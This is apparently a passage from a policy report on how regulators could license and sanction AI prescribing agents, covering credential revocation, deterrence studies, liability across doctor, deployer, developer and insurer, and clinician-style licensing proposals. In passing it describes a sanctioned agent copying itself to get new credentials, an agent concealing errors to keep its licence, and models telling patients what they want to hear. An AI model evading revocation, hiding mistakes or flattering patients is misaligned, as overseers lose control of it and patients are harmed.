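Published standards already cover most of the parts Tarn's scheme would need, but few were written for AI agents. Much of the work on agents consists of drafts by individuals, which are easy to mistake for standards. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A draft adopted by an IETF working group has more support but still isn't a standard.

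| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published standards | OAuth 2.0, the usual system for access tokens, with its rules for revoking and exchanging them; lists of revoked certificates; verifiable credentials; the OpenID Foundation's FAPI rules for high-risk services such as banking |
| Drafts adopted by an IETF working group, as of early 2026 | OAuth 2.1; a method for carrying identity and authority from one organisation to another |
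| Individual drafts, as of early 2026 | Agent Authorization Profile; Agentic JWT; Agent Passport System |
| Research proposals | AIP; VERA; Agent Authenticator |

Some individual drafts are at a very early stage. Prakash found that the authorisation section of one of them read "TODO Security".

The OpenID Foundation also has a Shared Signals Framework, which lets companies send each other security alerts, including notices that a credential has been withdrawn. In Liu, Yu and Zhang's gateway test, the framework delivered the notice correctly each time, but it doesn't cover what happens between the receiver and its gateways. South's white paper, which is advice rather than a standard, describes revocation along delegation chains as largely unsolved. NIST, whose identity scale the DEA uses for doctors, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, cited in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026).

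The biggest gap arises when an agent works across organisations. South finds that existing standards work well when one company controls both the agent and its tools, but may fall short when several companies are involved. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that a company's controls do not extend to its agents' dealings with other companies' agents. They list standards for agent identity among the things still missing.

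Prescribing is easier than the general case because a regulator can make every service and pharmacy follow the same rules. A state could build most of Tarn's scheme from published standards, but it would have to write some rules itself, such as how often pharmacies must download the status list and what they should do when it is unavailable. It should be wary of relying on an individual draft, which its author can rewrite at any time and expires after six months unless someone renews it.

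## Deciding who bears the sanction

Even if pharmacies stop accepting Tarn's prescriptions within minutes, the regulator still has to decide whom that should hurt. The argument for giving somebody the same reason to be careful that Dr Lindqvist had goes like this:

1. Revocation deters prescribers from misusing their authority because they would lose their livelihood.
2. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose.
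3. So a credential makes an agent's prescribing accountable only if losing it costs some person or company.

Both premises are less certain than they look. The conclusion also has a gap, because revocation might do some good without deterring anybody.

### What revocation does to prescribers

The loss can be large. In June 2026 the DEA (2026) announced a settlement that bars a New York doctor and a nurse practitioner from holding a registration for 20 years. The doctor used to own a cash-only practice that focused on prescribing controlled drugs, so the ban rules out that business for most of a career. A dermatologist who writes a dozen such prescriptions a year would lose much less from the same ban.

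It is harder to show that the threat changes what other prescribers do. Donahoe's *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* examines 540 DEA actions that shut down prescribers, pharmacies or distributors between 2006 and 2014. When the DEA closed a pharmacy that would have sold 100 doses of opioids, supply in the county fell by 146 doses on average. The other 46 doses came from cutbacks at other pharmacies in the county, which Donahoe attributes to deterrence. For prescribers, the study can't separate deterrence from the effect of removing the prescriber, because its data cover shipments to pharmacies, not prescriptions.

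*Disrupting drug markets* (Soliman, 2025) found that a crackdown on a single doctor cut opioid dispensing in the county by 10%, and that the reduction grew over time. Deterrence could explain some of that growth. But about 1% of opioid prescribers accounted for nearly half of all doses (Soliman, *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market*, American Economic Association, 2025), so removing one of them could cause a large reduction even if no other doctor noticed.

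The two studies disagree about side effects. Soliman found that heroin deaths rose by half after crackdowns, but that prescription opioid deaths fell by two for each extra heroin death. Donahoe found no rise in heroin deaths. For pharmacies, Soliman found that sales in nearby areas rose enough to cancel the local fall. This could be consistent with Donahoe's result, which compares pharmacies within a county, if customers drove to another pharmacy nearby. Both studies found that overdose deaths fell overall.

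The evidence is therefore better for removal than for deterrence. The letter trials described earlier give deterrence a little support, since doctors prescribed less after an official wrote to them, but nobody in those trials lost a registration. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards consider revocation for repeated wrongdoing because it both signals that the board won't tolerate the behaviour and can prevent harm to patients. It is also uncertain whether discipline reforms the doctors who go back to work. *Addressing Recidivism*, an introduction to a journal's special section on the subject, calls the data on repeat offenders "sparse".

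### Removing a dangerous agent

Someone who rejects the argument above could therefore reply that removing the holder from practice is enough to justify revocation. This reply is even stronger for agents than for doctors, because one decision can stop every copy of an agent without ending anyone's career.

But revocation comes too late to help patients the agent has already harmed. In the earlier example, a bad update to Tarn's agent caused 9,700 harmful renewals before pharmacies refused its prescriptions. Testing the update before release might have protected those patients, but Tarn needs a reason to pay for the test.

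Removal also lasts only if it is hard to return. A doctor who has been barred from practice can't easily get a second medical degree under another name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" close it to escape its debts and start another.

The third step claims too much if it means that a credential is useless unless its loss hurts someone, because a regulator can still use the credential to stop an agent. But nobody would have a reason to prevent the harm, and anybody could start again the next day.

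### Whether an agent can have something to lose

Arbel and colleagues challenge the second premise. They argue that a competent agent, even one without a salary or feelings, will refrain from harmful behaviour if the penalty sets back its goals more than the behaviour advances them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that an AI system that owned property could lose it, and suggests forcing agents to pay for their own computing power or giving them bank accounts that deactivate when empty.

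*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues instead that AI agents can't be punished the way humans can, and that making them legal persons would be impractical.

Arbel and colleagues may be right about long-running agents with stable goals, but Tarn's agent isn't like that. Each instance lasts about three minutes, and a suspension would come days later and stop other copies instead. The threat of suspension would deter an instance only if it knew about the penalty, expected the regulator to catch it, and gave weight to what happens to copies it will never interact with. Researchers could test part of this by telling some instances that careless renewals lead to suspension and checking whether they make fewer mistakes than instances that weren't told.

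Even if the threat of losing its licence influenced an agent's behaviour, it would also give the agent a reason to conceal errors, as it does a doctor, but nobody could prosecute the agent for lying. Until there is good evidence that penalties work on agents, regulators should assume that they don't and impose them on a person or company instead.

### One bad renewal and five possible bearers

Carol Jessup takes lisinopril, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels in people whose kidneys are failing. Tarn's agent therefore asks patients about recent kidney tests. In March Tarn deletes the question because many patients can't answer it and give up. Jessup's kidneys have been getting worse since the winter. The agent renews her tablets for 90 days, and three weeks later she is in hospital. She recovers, but the hospital bills and lost wages come to $150,000.

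Dr Harker, who now works for Tarn, was the named prescriber and never saw the request. The regulator and the courts could put the consequences on any of five parties:

| Bearer | Who pays Jessup | Who is stopped | Could the bearer have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Harker | He or his insurer | Dr Harker, while Tarn uses another doctor's name | Hardly, because he never saw her answers |
| Tarn, the deployer | Tarn | All of Tarn's renewals, or those for lisinopril | Yes, by keeping the question |
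| Osprey's developer | The developer | Possibly every service that uses Osprey | Hardly, because Tarn made the change |
| An insurer or a bond | The insurer or the bond, up to a limit | Nobody, unless the insurer cancels the policy | Only by insisting on tests beforehand |
| A separate legal entity for the agent | The entity, up to what it owns | The entity, until its owners set up another | Only through whoever controls its software |

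Tarn is the best choice to bear the sanction here because it made the change and could have tested it. Suppose a test costs $200,000 per release and catches every serious fault. If one release in twenty has such a fault, and the regulator detects half of the faulty releases, Tarn would lose its licence once in every forty untested releases. A company that cared only about money would pay for the test only if losing the licence would cost it more than $8 million.

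That figure is useful for judging the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a think tank's model bill that would give the licence to the company that operates the AI. The company would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, for example $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. It would also need a surety bond of at least $50,000, which is a third party's guarantee to pay if the company fails to. The bond alone would cover a third of Jessup's loss and would hardly influence Tarn's decision about testing.

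The bill also requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns 10% or more of the company. Unless the regulator asks for more, an owner whose last company lost its licence without anyone being convicted of a crime could pass the check. Applicants should also have to disclose earlier revocations.

#### What insurance can do

Insurance is the most reliable way to pay Jessup, especially if Tarn has spent its money by the time she sues. The Cicero Institute's bill would require the cover to continue after the company closes, until a year after the deadline for patients to bring malpractice claims.

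Insurance policies written for one doctor may be too small for an agent, because the same mistake can harm many patients at once. If one in a hundred of those 9,700 harmful renewals led to a claim as large as Jessup's, the 97 claims would come to about $14.6 million. A policy with a $3 million total limit would cover about a fifth of that. Regulators should follow the bill's instruction to take the number of patients into account.

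Insurance also weakens the company's reason to be careful. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging more after a claim, requiring a deductible, or refusing to cover untested versions. But an insurer that has seen very few claims against prescribing agents has to guess the right price. Insurance should therefore pay the patient while the threat to the licence remains with Tarn.

#### When the fault lies in the model

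If a new release of Osprey had made the agent skip the kidney question, Osprey's developer would deserve more of the blame. The American College of Physicians wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform. According to the newsletter Penultimate, AMA policy places liability on whoever can best manage the system's risk, so developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures.

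*The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that developers could have a duty to build agents that follow the law, and users could have a duty to avoid illegal agents. Deployers could be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) if their agents break the law.

Jessup shouldn't have to work out whether the fault was in Osprey or in Tarn's instructions. She should be able to claim from Tarn, which could then recover the money from Osprey's developer if it can prove the fault was in Osprey. That may be difficult to prove. The Cicero Institute's bill makes companies keep a copy of each version of their software for two years, so that investigators can replay a decision, but it exempts third-party components that the companies can't inspect, such as general-purpose language models. Investigators could see that Tarn had deleted a question but might never learn that Osprey had changed.

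#### A company for the agent

A separate legal entity would give the agent something it could lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares such an entity to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner set aside for a slave to manage. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. If Tarn put $50,000 into such an entity, Jessup would recover at most $50,000, and Tarn could keep the profits it had already taken out.

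A company could hide in the same way behind an A-corp, the AI-run company described earlier. The law could require the A-corp to hold enough money for likely claims and make its owners liable for the rest. But then the owners would bear the sanction, and the A-corp would add little beyond clear accounts.

A state doesn't need to decide whether Tarn is a legal person before licensing it. Blycha and colleagues propose a scheme that could attach obligations to an AI agent later if the law recognised the agent as a person.

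### The doctor who gets the blame

Dr Harker could lose his licence over a decision he had no part in. Utah's promise not to discipline named prescribers removes that risk for some doctors, but patients can still sue them. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on AI misdiagnosis, argues that current law puts most of the liability on clinicians and shields developers, even for errors that clinicians are unlikely to detect. It proposes that liability should increase as a system becomes more independent of meaningful human review.

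Reading each file would give Dr Harker real control, but Tarn handles 5,000 renewals an hour. At two minutes a file, reading them all would take 167 doctors working without a break.

Doctors who do read the files may still be reluctant to overrule the agent. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold a doctor liable for rejecting AI advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, doctors may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for ignoring a right one. The review also cites a report that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

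LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American prescribers what they thought of AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Support was very low:

| Prescription | Patients without complex conditions | Patients with complex conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
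| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, any risk | 5% or less | 5% or less |

About two-thirds of respondents would permit AI prescribing only if the agent sent cases to a clinician when its confidence fell below a set level. Just 5.3% wanted AI companies to set that level. For the rule to work, the agent has to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the decisions it rates as 95% certain are right. The rule might not have saved Jessup, because an agent that no longer asks about kidney tests may find nothing in her answers that lowers its confidence.

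The researchers then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI agent had newly prescribed. In the four versions of the story, the agent had either high or low confidence, and either acted alone or sent the case to a clinician, who agreed with it. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

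On average, respondents gave the three organisations more responsibility than the two individuals in every version. The gap was smallest when the agent had told the clinician it was unsure and the clinician agreed anyway. Respondents blamed the agreeing clinician slightly less, by 0.16 points, when the agent had been confident.

The average for individuals includes the patient, whom respondents always rated lowest, so it may understate how responsible respondents thought clinicians were. The researchers also conclude that clinicians accept more liability when the AI communicates its uncertainty. But in those versions the clinician had also reviewed the case, which alone could explain the difference.

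The respondents' position is reasonable, although most of them worked in one university hospital system and doctors have an interest in saying that somebody else should pay. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated". A fair rule would hold Dr Harker responsible for the renewals he reviewed with enough time and information to refuse them, and Tarn responsible for the rest.

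### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some doctors and health policy researchers want to license the AI itself. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, suggest treating it like a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Under their proposal, developers would license the base model, according to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises the stages:

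1. The model passes tests in each skill it will use.
2. It works under supervision in an accredited hospital or clinic, as a doctor does in residency.
3. The licence states which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much independence.
4. The developer repeats the tests every year and reports on the model's performance.
5. A digital licensing board investigates complaints. It can put the model on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes a list of disciplined models.

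The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk tasks and for work done under restricted licences. The developer would become liable as the model gained independence, for example on lower-risk tasks.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes a model that takes patient histories in a rural clinic. It would first have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, then work under supervision. The licence would cover one setting and need renewal every year or two, and it might not include prescribing. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the scheme, and the clinic would share responsibility for safety.

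The proposals differ over exams. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that regulators no longer learn much from a board-style exam, because a model can do well on test questions and still invent facts or tell patients what they want to hear. Bressman is probably right, since the error in Jessup's renewal came from a missing question that no exam would have covered. Supervised practice would be more likely to reveal the problem, but only if Tarn had to repeat some of it after changing the agent.

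They also license different things. Bergman says that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", and licensing that layer fits Jessup's case better than licensing the base model. If a board revoked Osprey's licence because of Tarn's deletion, the developer and every other service that used the model would lose sales over somebody else's mistake.

*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial published alongside the 2025 proposal, calls the question of who takes responsibility and liability "thorny". The comparison with clinicians is weakest here. Probation makes a doctor careful because she fears further discipline, but a model on probation improves only if someone changes it. The public list of disciplined models might be the more effective sanction, because hospitals would be reluctant to buy from a developer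 whose models kept appearing on it.

### Large companies, small companies and unregistered agents

Companies that build clinical AI are lobbying for a national licence, according to *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, a report in the trade publication GRIP. They say separate approval in every state slows innovation. That may be true, but established companies also gain when a licence is expensive. If testing and legal work cost $2 million, a company with two million patients pays $1 per patient, while a new company with 10,000 patients pays $200.

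A regulator can reduce the disadvantage by basing fees and bonds on the number of patients, and by publishing its test cases so that small companies don't have to create their own. It shouldn't lower the safety standard for small companies, because Jessup's kidneys would be no safer with a small company than with a large one. The Cicero Institute's bill would automatically grant a temporary licence if the regulator misses its deadline and the company swears that it meets the requirements. This helps small companies survive the wait, but a pharmacist who saw that licence would be relying on the company's own word.

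A company can also grow too large to suspend. If Tarn's managers knew that the regulator would hesitate to cut off two million patients, the threat of suspension would give them little reason to be careful.

Because the agent is software, the regulator could order Tarn to restore February's version, which still asked about kidney tests, an option it doesn't have with doctors. It could also make Tarn pay for doctors to contact the patients whose prescriptions the agent had renewed since then. Most people would keep getting their tablets. Daily fines, which the Cicero Institute's bill allows for unlicensed services, could apply here too, as long as they rose with the company's revenue.

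The regulator should also limit how many patients a service takes on before it has a good safety record. The bill allows such caps during the trial period. But it exempts patients with several chronic conditions or in areas short of doctors, if a doctor refers them. Those patients could make up much of Tarn's business.

Registration could also expose patients to surveillance if every personal assistant needed a licence and a record of its acts, because the register could show who was asking about depression or an abortion. The scheme only requires Tarn to register because it prescribes, so Jessup's own assistant can stay private. An investigator would need Jessup's answers to find out why the agent renewed her tablets, so Tarn has to keep them for a time. The law could let investigators see them only after a complaint or with a court order.

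Some agents will never register. Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, an agent without a clear owner can't register at all, and one that has lost contact with its owner loses its authority when its credential expires. Systems that follow the scheme would then refuse its requests. Pharmacies could likewise refuse its prescriptions. The Cicero Institute's bill would also penalise anyone who knowingly helps an unlicensed service.

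Refusing an agent's prescriptions doesn't stop it from giving advice. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT said there was no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a combination prescribers know is dangerous. A patient with both drugs at home could act on that answer without involving a pharmacy. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients whether they have had such advice from AI. A doctor could then be liable for failing to ask about an unlicensed chatbot she had never used.
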